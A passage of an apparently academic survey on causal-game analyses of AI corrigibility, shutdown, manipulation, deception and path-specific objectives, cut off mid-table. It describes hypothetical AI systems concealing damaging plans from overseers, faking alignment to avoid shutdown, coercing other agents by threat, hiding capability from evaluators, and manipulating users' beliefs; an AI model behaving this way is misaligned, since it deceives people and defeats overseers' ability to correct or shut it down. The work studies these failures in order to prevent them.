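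In an assistance game, the system may obey a request because it is evidence of what the human wants, but it may also override the request if it thinks it knows better. *The Veto Variable* cites a result that an agent with a good model of a fallible person can do better by acting on the preferences it infers than by following the person's literal instructions. An obedient system gives up that gain, but the gain depends on the model being good. In another of Carey and Everitt's examples, the system deliberately distorts the human's report, decodes it using a mistaken model, and acts on the wrong preference.

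Constrained optimisation imposes the three conditions as constraints, so it meets them whenever some policy can. But the definitions of vigilance and caution both include the human's true utility function. Carey and Everitt point out that a designer who had that function could build a system to maximise it, and that the purpose of a shutdown button is to protect people when the designer has got it wrong. They suggest approximating caution with penalties for large or irreversible effects, which don't require an exact account of human values. Obedience doesn't require one either, but someone still has to define shutdown. For example, cutting the power to a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous.

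### Later work on obedience

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, proposes another way to achieve obedience. In the motivating example, an agent heads for a target across a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a button off the direct route disables these requests. Hudson lets the agent refuse requests at no cost, and then rewards each action with the value it would have had if the agent refused, plus a small bonus for accepting. The agent maximises this reward one step at a time. With invented values and a bonus of 0.1:

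| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Disable requests first, refuse shutdown | 8 | 8 |
| Disable requests first, accept shutdown | 8 | 8.1 |

The agent now goes directly to the target and accepts a request if one comes. If the agent loses nothing by disabling requests, the method doesn't rule out the detour, because it then scores the same as the direct route. Hudson also relies on the original goal to keep the human well enough informed to request shutdown and to ensure that shutdown does no harm.

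Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that technical solutions of this general kind greatly reduce performance. Hudson proves that, under certain conditions, the transformed goal performs as well as the original until a request arrives, so obedience alone need not greatly reduce performance. Thorstad also questions how often systems would resist shutdown when continuing would be catastrophic, because other goals, such as respect for human preferences, may outweigh self-preservation. This objection doesn't affect Carey and Everitt's theorem, which doesn't address how likely a system is to break the conditions.

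### What a vigilant overseer has to know

Vigilance depends on what the overseer can observe, so a vigilant overseer can still be badly informed. Suppose a system's plan is either good, worth 10, or damaging, worth −50, while shutdown is worth 0. The system knows which kind of plan it has.

| Chance that the plan is damaging | Average if the system tells the overseer | Average if it tells them nothing |
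|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 4 |
| 30% | 7 | 0 |

If the chance of a damaging plan is 10%, an uninformed overseer should let the system continue, because doing so yields 4 on average. The system meets all three conditions even though it conceals every damaging plan. If the chance is 30%, a vigilant overseer with no other information has to shut the system down every time. An overseer who wrongly believes the chance is 10% lets it run, which yields −8 on average. The overseer therefore needs an accurate estimate of this chance, which depends on how the system will behave later as well as what it has done so far. An overseer who knows nothing can be vigilant by requesting shutdown every time, but then the system is useless.

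The theorem also requires the overseer to be vigilant with probability one. A small extension of the proof shows that if the overseer fails to request a needed shutdown with probability p, and continuing is never worse than shutdown by more than L, expected utility is at least −pL. With one lapse in 1,000 and a maximum loss of 500, this lower bound is −0.5, but the bound offers little reassurance if the possible loss is a catastrophe.

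People are poorly suited to standing by an emergency button. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), vigilance decays when someone monitors a process that rarely demands action. Asking for their attention more often can also backfire. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a reviewer who receives five requests a day with one who receives five hundred and starts approving them automatically, though its results come from modelling, not studies of people. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in a system's output to see whether the overseer catches them. This could reveal lapses in attention, but would not show whether the overseer has enough information to judge a real plan.

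### Getting the system to supply the information

Even a system that shares the human's goals may have reason to bypass an overseer who knows less than it does. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) models the overseer as a second player with the same payoff as the system. In one example, an assistant has code for deleting files and knows whether the code suits the old or new version of an operating system. Only the human knows which version is installed. The four combinations of code version and installed version are equally likely, and not running the code has a payoff of 0.

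| Installed version | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the human's best policy is to allow the code only on the new version, which gives an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old-version code without asking and waits only when it has new-version code. This is the best pair of policies when the two can't communicate.

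If the assistant could tell the human which code it had, the human could permit only the matching combinations and get 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that a system can always defer without loss if it can communicate everything it observes to a rational human. But in some cases, allowing limited communication or giving the human more information makes the system defer less often under the best policy. These results assume a single round in which asking the human does not itself lower the payoff.

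Existing methods don't ensure that the system will pass on what it knows. Causal indifference gives it no reason to inform the human properly. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, comes closer by giving the system separate rewards, in strict order of priority, for waiting for the human, preserving the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding large effects and doing the task. Nayebi proves that in a single round the best policy is to wait and send only true messages. But the truthfulness reward penalises only false statements, so a system that says nothing still receives that reward in full.

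Nayebi criticises Carey and Everitt's framework for needing an explicit human utility baseline, but relies on their theorem to show that the new design benefits people. Nayebi simply assumes vigilance and caution, and shows that without such assumptions a system can accept correction and still do harm on average. According to Carey's thesis, what is missing is a theory of how to give a system an incentive to supply everything the overseer needs to remain vigilant.

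## Manipulation and deception defined inside a game

A system affects what its overseer does whether it tells the truth, lies or leaves something out. Teaching and warning influence people, as flattery and threats do. A definition of manipulation or deception therefore has to require more than influence, for example that the target ends up worse off, that the system meant to mislead them, or that they did not notice the influence.

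### Influence that leaves the target worse off

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, study AI assistants that learn their goals from people's feedback while acting alongside other people's assistants. One assistant may gain by interfering with the feedback another receives, because this changes what the other learns to pursue.

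Their analysis relies on an *influence incentive*. At a Nash equilibrium, a player has an influence incentive on a variable if switching to some worse policy would change the variable, however the other players optimally responded. Unlike the single-player incentive, this also covers side effects. In an informal summary with the same title, Ward (2022) defines a manipulation incentive as an influence incentive on another player's action that lowers that player's utility. If the influence raises the other player's utility, it is a cooperation incentive.

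In the vaccine game, two teams each consist of a person and an AI assistant, and the assistants can make two types of vaccine. The reward of team j is

R_j = θ_j N₁ + (1 − θ_j) N₂,

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of doses of each type, and θ_j, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the person on that team favours type one. Only that person knows θ_j. Each person states which type they prefer, and then each assistant makes either 90 doses of one type or 50 of each. One assistant can also commit to destroying all the vaccine unless the person on the other team withholds their preference.

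To see why the threat benefits the threatening team, suppose that θ is 0.9 for that team and 0.2 for the target team, and that all doses count for both teams. If the target says nothing, its assistant makes 50 doses of each type, because 90 doses of one type chosen blindly would be worth only 45 on average.

| | Threatening team's reward | Target team's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both people state their preferences | 90 | 90 |
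| The target gives in and says nothing | 131 | 68 |
| The assistant carries out the threat | 0 | 0 |

The target does best to give in, and gets 68 instead of 90, so the assistant has a manipulation incentive.

The proposed remedy is a *shared value prior*, an assumption built into the assistants that people want similar things. In this game, the assumption is that the two values of θ differ by less than 1/18. That number comes from comparing the assistants' options. Making 90 doses of type one is worth 90θ, while making 50 of each is worth 50θ + 50(1 − θ) = 50. Type one alone is better only if θ is above 5/9, which is 1/2 + 1/18. By the same reasoning, type two alone is better only if θ is below 4/9, which is 1/2 − 1/18. If the two people favour different types, one value of θ is above 1/2 and the other is below. Since they differ by less than 1/18, both lie between 4/9 and 5/9, and 50 of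 each is the better choice for both teams.

An assistant that silenced the other person would miss this information. Ward and colleagues argue that a system will manipulate someone's action only if that is worth more than seeing what the action would have been, and that the prior makes seeing it more valuable. In this game, however, the information is worth little. When θ is between 1/2 and 5/9, 90 doses of type one are worth between 45 and 50, so switching to 50 of each gains at most 5. The threat stops being worthwhile mainly because the two teams now want almost the same thing. Once the target's assistant makes 50 of each, it could make nothing worth more to the threatening team.

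In a comment on Ward's summary, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah suggested that this is a temporary solution at best, because once an assistant has learned all it can about its reward, it no longer needs the person's feedback and can start to manipulate them. Shah was also wary of building in an assumption that might be false. Ward accepted both points and suggested that the benefit might last longer if the assistant stayed uncertain, for example because people are unsure what they want or their preferences change over time. Ward was unsure about endorsing the prior, but thought that an assumption that encourages cooperation was the right type of solution, and had not found a more robust one.

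The force of Shah's objection depends on whether the assumption is true. If the two values of θ differ by less than 1/18, an assistant that knows both of them can gain at most 5 by changing what the other assistant makes. If they are 0.9 and 0.2, an assistant that discovers this gains 41 from the threat.

Manipulation can also make feedback useless to everyone else. Ward proves that if a manipulator can make a target do anything, and does not care which targets do what, an observer can learn nothing about the target's preferences from its behaviour. Ward adds that an observer who doesn't know whether the manipulation has happened faces the same problem, even if it hasn't.

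The definition of manipulation as influence that makes the target worse off is both too broad and too narrow. A chess program that plays a strong move influences its opponent's reply and leaves the opponent worse off than a weak move would, but nobody calls that manipulation. Some apparent manipulation, meanwhile, may benefit its target. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) mentions paternalistic nudges as a possible example.

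The definition also fails on the flattery game from the start of the report. At that game's equilibrium, candour and flattery give the assistant the same payoff, so it has no worse policy to compare with and, under the definition, no influence incentive on anything. Yet the user gets about 2.67, and would get 4 if the assistant were always candid.

### Deception without beliefs or intentions

Whether AI systems have beliefs or intentions is contentious, so Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, defined deception without them. A system has an incentive to deceive a target about some fact if three conditions hold:

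1. The system has an influence incentive on the target's decision.
2. It would have no such incentive if the target could observe the fact.
3. The target decides differently from how they would if they could observe the fact.

In the shutdown game, an AI system is equally likely to be aligned with people or unaligned, and only the system knows which. An aligned system gets 1 for helping people and −1 for not helping, and an unaligned system gets the reverse. Either type also gets 10 if the human leaves it running and −10 if the human shuts it down. The human gets 1 for shutting down an unaligned system or leaving an aligned one running, and −1 otherwise.

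At equilibrium, the system always helps and the human never shuts it down. Helping is against an unaligned system's preferences, but it gets 9 by helping and would get −9 by revealing its type. The human gets 0 on average, compared with 1 if the system's behaviour revealed its type. Ward and colleagues prove that no policy is better for the target than a truthful one when a system affects the target's payoff only through the target's decision, as it does here.

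They also apply the definition to two harder cases. In one, an AI system predicts whether a diamond is in a vault and is rewarded only for accuracy. It gives its prediction in coordinates so precise that the human can't understand them. The human learns nothing, so under the definition, the system has an incentive to deceive, even though it gains nothing from the human's confusion.

In the other, an AI system in a nuclear command centre can deliver or withhold an intelligence report that it has not read. Its goal is to prevent a launch, whereas the human wants to launch only if an attack is coming. If the chance of an attack is 70%, a human without the report would always launch, so the system delivers it. If the chance is 30%, a human without the report would never launch, so the system withholds it. This meets the definition of an incentive to deceive, even though the system doesn't know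 what the report says.

A developer who wants strong assurance that a system never misleads anyone may prefer a definition this broad. It is less useful for explaining why someone was misled, because it does not distinguish incomprehensible coordinates from a false show of alignment.

### Belief and intention read from behaviour

Philosophers commonly define deception as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver does not hold. In *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), Ward, Toni, Belardinelli and Everitt translated this into structural causal games. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use the resulting definitions, which refer only to how players behave:

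- **Belief:** A player believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the statement was false.
- **Intention:** A player intends an outcome if it would be willing to choose another policy were that outcome guaranteed anyway.
- **Deception:** A player deceives a target about a statement if it intentionally causes the target's decision, the target falsely believes the statement, and the player itself does not believe it.

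A war game illustrates these definitions. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. The signaller defends or retreats, and the target sees this and decides whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 if the target doesn't attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The target gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone.

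| Signaller's policy | Signaller's average | Target's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Defend only when strong | 2.8 | 1 |
| Defend only when strong, if the target could never attack | 3 | 0.9 |

At equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. When the signaller is weak, the target acts as it would if it had seen that the signaller was strong. It would have attacked if it had seen that the signaller was weak, so it falsely believes that the signaller is strong. The signaller intends to prevent an attack, because it would switch to the honest policy if there were no danger of attack. It also does not believe that it is strong, so it deceives the target.

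The definition gives a more plausible answer about the diamond. Even if the human's guess were guaranteed, the system would not switch to plain language, because it would lose its reward for precision. It therefore does not intend to affect the guess. However, the unread report still counts as deception when an attack is coming. The system withheld the report to prevent a launch, and the human acts as though no attack were coming. The definition requires only that the deceiver does not believe the false statement, and the system has no belief about the attack either way.

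Reading beliefs from behaviour has odd results even in the war game. A signaller that always defends acts the same whether it is strong or weak, so by this test it has no belief about its own strength, even though it has observed that strength. The target's "false belief" is also weaker than the term suggests. At equilibrium, the target knows that the signaller always defends and that one signaller in ten is weak, so it knowingly accepts a 10% risk of being wrong.

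Sahbane and colleagues trained signallers in this game and in another, where the signaller sees a number from 0 to 2 and the target bets on it after hearing the signaller's report. The signaller usually gains from a correct bet, but one time in ten it gains more if the target bets on the next number up. Since the reports are usually true, the target does best by following them.

| Training method | War game | Number game |
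|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | Deceptive | Deceptive |
| Training without the signaller's effect on the target's decision | Best honest policy | Learns nothing useful |
| Shielding | Best honest policy | Best honest policy |

The middle row shows a path-specific objective. It fails in the number game because the signaller can gain only by influencing the target, and the method removes helpful as well as deceptive influence. Shielding instead checks each candidate policy against the definition of deception and accepts only those that pass. It succeeds in both games, but it has to examine every possible situation and start from a policy already known to be safe. The games are small enough to solve by hand, and the target's policy was fixed during training, so the experiments show that the definition can be applied automatically, but not that this would work at scale.

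### Which effects a system intends

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) develops the account of intention in more detail. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if he were guaranteed the money anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

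The formal version compares a policy π with an alternative π̂. The system intends the values of a set of variables Y if

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y held at its values under π],

and no smaller set would be enough. The requirement of a smallest set excludes side effects such as Alice's car. The definition also applies only to situations where the system makes a difference. A recommender that shows addictive videos intends the user to keep watching, but not if the user has fallen asleep with the app running, since the video would have played on regardless.

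Intention also depends on beliefs. In a standard philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car from nerves and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis did not intend this death, because in his model of the situation the pedestrian and his uncle were different people. The causal diagram used to judge a system's intentions therefore has to represent the world as the system models it.

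Intention has the same graphical criterion as the instrumental control incentive, but the two can differ for particular payoffs, as in the earlier example of the plain and persuasive answers. The plain answer had quality 0.7, and the persuasive one had quality 0.5 but gained 0.4 by shifting the rater's opinion. If the plain answer were guaranteed to produce the same shift, it would earn 1.1, more than the persuasive answer's 0.9. The assistant therefore intends the shift.

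If we swap the two qualities, the persuasive answer earns 1.1 and a plain answer with the shift guaranteed earns only 0.9, so the shift alone does not explain the choice. However, the definition allows for several reasons at once, as when someone gives to charity to help people, impress friends and save tax. The plain answer would earn 1.1 if both the shift and the higher quality were guaranteed, but not if only one were, so the assistant counts as intending both. This is debatable, because the assistant would give the persuasive answer even to a rater whose opinion could not shift.

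The definition captures what lawyers call direct intent, which excludes harm that someone foresees but does not want. A recommender that polarises its users as a by-product of showing popular videos would not intend to polarise them, even if the effect was predictable. A rule against manipulation that required direct intent would not cover this recommender.

### Testing language models for intention and belief

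Since developers usually cannot inspect a system's model of the world, *The Reasons that Agents Act* also gives a behavioural version of the definition. If a tester guarantees an outcome and the system changes its policy in response, the system intended that outcome. The two versions agree when the system acts optimally under every such intervention and changes its policy only if it strictly gains by doing so.

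The paper applies this test to GPT-4, a language model released in 2023:

- When a user having a suspected heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. This suggests that it intended to get the user medical help.
- After an instruction to make the user say "banana", GPT-4 gave hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped if the user had already mentioned a banana, but not if they had mentioned an apple.
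- When the instructions said that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 first steered the user towards "monkey", and then changed its hints once the user had said it. The intermediate step was therefore intended too.

In another case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the text so that the user would learn to make C-4. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it resembles Louis. Or the mention of C-4 may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful.

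Unlike an intervention in a causal model, a sentence in a prompt that guarantees an outcome also gives the system new information and may change its goals. A tester could reduce this problem by wording the same guarantee in many different ways, but these demonstrations did not.

Later tests infer belief and intention from other patterns of behaviour. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) asks models to follow chains of links, some with a link missing. It infers a hidden objective if a model does consistently better on one type of chain, and infers the model's belief from its answer to a simpler question about the same missing link. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) treats a belief as something a model affirms consistently across related questions, and finds that larger models are more consistent. But consistent answers do not necessarily reveal what a model has learned. In *Confidently Deceptive*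 (2026), some models with a planted backdoor gave false answers and also reported strong belief in them.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that people infer too much from many such tests. A program could flip one coin to decide whether to say it will trade on inside information, and another to decide whether to say it will admit this. A quarter of the time it would say that it will trade and conceal the trade, but nothing in the program selects concealment because of its effect on anyone. A language model's sampled answers can look deceptive in the same way, even if the model assigned a higher probability to the truth. A gap between its answers to two types of question might also come from a habit of completing chains, without any aim to mislead.

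Shkolnikov's proposed check, which resembles the test for intention, compares cases where a false answer benefits the model with cases where it doesn't. For example, a trading agent that has made an illegal profit benefits from denying the trade, but an agent that made no such trade gains nothing by falsely confessing. If a model favours false answers only where they help, the benefit probably contributes to its choice. In experiments on two families of open-weight models, Shkolnikov found behaviour that looked deceptive but did not find the proposed mechanism behind it. Other interventions showed that what the recipient knew affected the model's preference for misleading them.

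Even then, the goal may come from the prompt, as it did when GPT-4 received instructions about bananas. The source of the goal matters when deciding whether a model developed deception independently, but it matters less to the person the model misleads.

### Influence the target does not notice

Teachers and doctors also intend to influence people, so intent alone is not enough for manipulation. A common definition adds that the influence is covert. Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and think covertness is probably required. When a person knows that a system is influencing them, they call it persuasion if the person agrees to it and coercion if not. By this standard, the threat in the vaccine game is coercion, because the target knows what is happening and makes a sensible choice under pressure.

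It is hard to decide what a person must be unaware of for influence to count as covert. Users may not know how a system makes decisions, how its developers trained it, or that an AI system is involved at all. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can say which of these matters without knowing the context. If any gap in understanding were enough, almost all influence by AI systems would be covert, because even their designers do not fully understand them. Researchers can't settle the question just by asking people whether they noticed, since people may be mistaken and being asked may prompt them to say yes.

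Some manipulation is done openly. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) gives the example of guilt trips, which can work on someone who recognises them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as deliberately circumventing or weakening a person's capacity to reason, with deception as a special case. This definition covers guilt trips, but it may also cover graphic images of the dangers of smoking. Carroll and colleagues note that such images can persuade people without giving them new information, yet don't clearly seem manipulative.

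*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective that is hidden from them. Whether an objective is hidden depends on what the user believes about the system's goals. Ordinary causal games cannot represent a user who is mistaken about those goals, because they assume that all players know the game, know that the others know it, and so on.

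*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) drops this assumption. Each player has its own multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) of the game and beliefs about the other players' diagrams. In the paper's example, a human evaluates an AI system that has high capability with probability 0.1 and low capability otherwise. The system can show either level, and gets 1 if the human deploys it and −1 if not. The human can see the true level and is testing for honesty. For the human, deploying an honest system is worth 1, deploying a dishonest one is worth −5, and not deploying is worth 0.

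The system wrongly believes that the human sees only what it shows, and that the human wants to deploy systems with low capability and reject those with high capability. It therefore always shows low capability and expects to be deployed every time. But the human deploys it only when its capability really is low, and rejects it the one time in ten that its capability is high and it hides this. If the system had been honest, the human would always have deployed it.

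A Nash equilibrium does not explain this behaviour well. It requires each player to respond optimally according to its own beliefs, but it doesn't require a player to expect sensible behaviour from the others. The human could act randomly in the game that only the system believes in, because the human thinks that game is not taking place. Foxabbott and colleagues instead work upwards from the deepest level of belief:

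1. The system thinks that the human expects honest reports, and so would deploy it whenever it shows low capability.
2. The system's best response is always to show low capability.
3. The human, who anticipates this and can see the true capability, deploys the system only when the report is true.

The system never deceives this human under the definition Sahbane and colleagues use, because the human has no false belief about the system's capability. The definition covers only deception that succeeds. A developer would still want to know that the system tried to deceive. To distinguish an attempt from a mistake, the developer would need a record of what the system believed about the test.

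Models of this kind could also make covertness more precise, though Foxabbott and colleagues do not use them for that. Suppose a user thinks an assistant is rewarded for accuracy, when it actually earns stars by inflating the user's opinion. The true diagram has a path from the answer through the user's opinion to the assistant's reward that is missing from the user's diagram. Another user might have the right diagram but underestimate how often the assistant flatters. Someone still has to decide which of these mistakes makes the influence covert, so there is still no neutral test. The modeller also has to find out what users believe about the assistant, and cannot infer this from their ratings alone.

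## Path-specific objectives

The redesigned recommender and most of the remedies for reward tampering work by removing arrows from a diagram. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt turned this idea into a general method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). The designer chooses a part of the world that the system should not use as a means to an end. Training then rewards each action as if that part of the world had developed without the system's influence.

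### Delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world *delicate* if it is both subtle and manipulable. It is subtle if designers would struggle to write a reward function for it, and manipulable if deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example. Everything else is *robust state*. For instance, a video company may know exactly what it is willing to pay for bandwidth, so its designers can put that cost into the reward.

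There are five reasons why a state may be hard to reward:

- No ranking exists, or writing one down would be wrong. A company should not decide which political views its users ought to hold.
- A ranking exists, but nobody trusts the designers to describe it accurately.
- The designers can write the reward but cannot enforce it. If the delicate state is the program that computes the reward, an altered program may no longer penalise the alteration.
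- The law forbids the reward. A trading system that earned reward for moving a market price might be committing market manipulation.
- The designers want to keep roles separate. A second system may rely on a measure of the first one's performance, much as a legal system may ask judges to apply the law without considering the political consequences.

Leaving the delicate state out of the reward function is not enough to remove the incentive to manipulate it. Suppose a trading system earns reward only for the number of shares it buys on a fixed budget. The share price isn't part of the reward, but the system can buy more shares by pushing the price down first.

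### Building the objective

The method relies on measuring how much of an effect travels along particular causal paths. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may change how well the drug works. The manufacturer wants to know whether a version that caused no headaches would still be effective. This depends on how each patient would respond to the drug while taking only as much aspirin as they would without the drug. Giving every patient the same dose of aspirin would not show this, because patients also take different amounts of aspirin for other reasons. The new version would not help any patients who take aspirin only when treated and benefit from the drug only in combination with aspirin.

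Pearl extends this idea to any set of paths. The analyst chooses which arrows to keep, cuts the others, and picks a reference action ā to compare with the action a. Each variable then follows its usual function, but a cut arrow delivers the value that its source would have had under ā:

new function = f(kept inputs, cut inputs at their values under ā, chance term).

The path-specific effect of a is the difference between the outcomes under a and under ā in this modified model.

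Farquhar and colleagues apply this to a system that acts repeatedly. At each step, the action A, the robust state S and the delicate state Z can all affect the next values of S and Z, as well as the reward. From the current step onwards, the designer cuts every arrow into Z from A or S. Cutting only the arrows from A would leave an indirect route through S. For example, a recommender might keep people watching for longer (a change in S), and the extra hours might shift their political beliefs (a change in Z). The arrows out of Z remain, including those from each value of Z to the next.

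With these cuts, the path-specific effect of an action becomes

U(a, Z_ā) − U(ā, Z_ā).

Here U is total reward, on the assumption that the system follows some expected policy π after the current step. Z_ā is the course that the delicate state would have taken under the reference action, which from here on is the *baseline*. The second term is the same for every candidate action, so the system only has to maximise the expected value of the first, which Farquhar and colleagues write as

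U_{π, Z_ā, a}.

In the earlier example, with plain answering as the baseline, the persuasive answer scores 0.5 and the plain one 0.7, so the assistant answers plainly.

The cut graph has no directed path from the action to the delicate state Z, so there can be no instrumental control incentive on Z, whatever numbers the model uses, by the criterion that Everitt and colleagues proved. The real environment still has the path, because people's beliefs still respond to what the system does. But the trained system behaves like an ordinary reward maximiser in a world where its actions could not affect Z, so the analyst has to read its incentives from the cut graph. Carroll and colleagues' paper on manipulation describes the general strategy as intentionally giving a system an incorrect causal model.

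A system with a path-specific objective gains nothing by changing beliefs or by preventing other people from changing them. A system told to keep the delicate state constant, however, might have reason to hide the news from its users, since news changes beliefs.

### Barging past someone on a path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way is slow, so an agent that takes it gets only a small reward. A person next to a river is blocking the short way, and the agent can push them into the water. The person's position is the delicate state.

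| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | Person falls into the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short way. A path-specific agent scores each plan as if the person were still standing on the path. The short way achieves nothing in that case, so the agent takes the long way. The next table compares the agents on the reward as written and on a corrected reward that subtracts 11 for barging.

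| Agent | Reward as written | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | 1.43 | 0.9 |

In this simple case, the designers could just add the penalty for barging. The method is meant for cases where they cannot write the corrected reward, so a low score on the written reward is acceptable.

The error-prone agent in the last row sometimes barges by accident. Once the person is in the river, it takes the short way and collects 10. The gap between 1.43 and 0.9 implies that it barges about once in twenty runs. An agent that took the long way even after an accident would get only about 0.5 on the corrected reward, because it would incur the same penalties without the occasional 10. The path-specific agent can adapt because it holds the person at their *current* position each time it decides.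 If the designer had fixed the position at the start, the agent would keep acting as if the path were blocked.

The payoffs listed do not penalize delay, so barging and then taking the long way would also score 1 under the path-specific objective. The objective removes the agent's reason to barge but does not give it a reason to refrain. A small penalty for each step would make taking the long way from the start the only optimal plan.

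### Choosing a baseline

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate how the delicate state would have developed:

- A *policy baseline* simulates what would happen if a trusted policy were choosing the actions.
- A *state baseline* uses a rule for how the delicate state usually changes, without modelling anyone's actions.
- A *fixed baseline* assumes that the delicate state stays as it is.

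In this invented example, a news app must choose which section to promote in the month before an election. Its reward is clicks, and the delicate state is the user's interest in politics. The user now clicks on 20% of political stories. The last two columns show which section the app would promote if the user clicked on 30% or 50% of sports stories.

| Objective | Assumed click rate for politics | Choice if sport gets 30% | Choice if sport gets 50% |
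|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 20% | Sport | Sport |
| State baseline, from past elections | 35% | Politics | Sport |
| Policy baseline, showing stories in date order | 40% | Politics | Sport |
| Ordinary, including the app's own influence | 60% | Politics | Politics |

When sport gets 50%, all three baselines stop the app from promoting politics to make users more political. When sport gets 30%, the fixed baseline leads to a poor choice because it leaves out the interest in politics that an election creates anyway. Farquhar and colleagues recommend a fixed baseline only if the delicate state is unlikely to change much. They consider the policy baseline the most principled option, but it requires simulating the whole system and finding a policy worth trusting, and even showing stories in date order favours publishers who post often.

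The baseline must not depend on the system's current action, even indirectly, because that would restore the path to the delicate state. An app that estimated "natural" interest from users who had just seen its own promotions would break this rule. The baseline should also not depend on the policy in training, since the usual guarantees that learning converges would then not apply.

The choice of baseline sometimes makes no difference. Using the persuasive answer as the baseline in the earlier example would add 0.4 to both answers' scores, so the plain answer would still score higher. The baseline matters when the delicate state changes the difference in reward between actions, as it does for politics and sport.

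In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) estimate how a recommender would change users by training a model of them on past interactions. They then define a range of safe shifts, such as those close to what would happen without interference from the system. This requires defining "without interference", and in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) point out that, in practice, the natural shift was the one that random recommendations would produce. They find the idea promising but the execution lacking.

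A baseline can also preserve a bad starting point. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* describes a user, Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob values each conspiracy post at −100 before the change and at 100 after it. A system that scores each post by his preferences at the time shows him the posts, accepting an initial loss for later gains. A system that always uses the preferences he had when it started, much like a fixed baseline, does not show him the posts. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, the same objective makes it keep showing him conspiracy posts, even though he would return to his original views if it stopped.

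### What experiments cannot measure

For a single decision, experiments can often estimate a path-specific score. If z stands for the rater's opinion, the score of the persuasive answer is

Σ_z E[U | persuasive, z] · P(z | plain).

Researchers would measure how common each opinion is after plain answers, then average the ratings of persuasive answers, weighting each opinion by its proportion. This works only if some people who read the persuasive answer keep the opinion a plain answer would have given them, or if the researchers can set opinions directly. The calculation also assumes that no hidden factor affects both opinions and ratings.

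With more than one step, experiments cannot in general determine the score. Pearl had left open which path-specific effects they can determine, and Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, answered the question for models without hidden common causes. Experiments fail to determine the effect exactly when some variable W meets three conditions:

1. A kept path runs from the action to W.
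2. A kept path runs from W to the outcome.
3. A cut path also runs from W to the outcome.

Avin and colleagues call W a *recanting witness*, because it has to behave as if the action were a along one path and ā along another. (Farquhar and colleagues restate this condition with a stray "no" that reverses it, but they draw the right conclusion.)

In a medical example, the drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. Researchers might ask how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. Experiments cannot answer this, because pneumonia affects survival both directly, which the question includes, and through antibiotics, which it excludes. Experiments can answer the same question about painkillers, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

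In a problem with delicate state, the robust state after the first action is a recanting witness. The following example adapts a counterexample from Avin and colleagues' proof. An app can show its usual feed (the baseline) or a new one. Some users stay all evening, and those who stay become interested in politics. The next day, the app earns 1 from each user who stayed and is interested, and 0 from everyone else. Staying is robust state and interest is delicate state. The table shows two possible populations, each with three equally common types of user.

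| Type of user | Population 1, usual feed | Population 1, new feed | Population 2, usual feed | Population 2, new feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Leaves | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| B | Stays | Leaves | Stays | Leaves |
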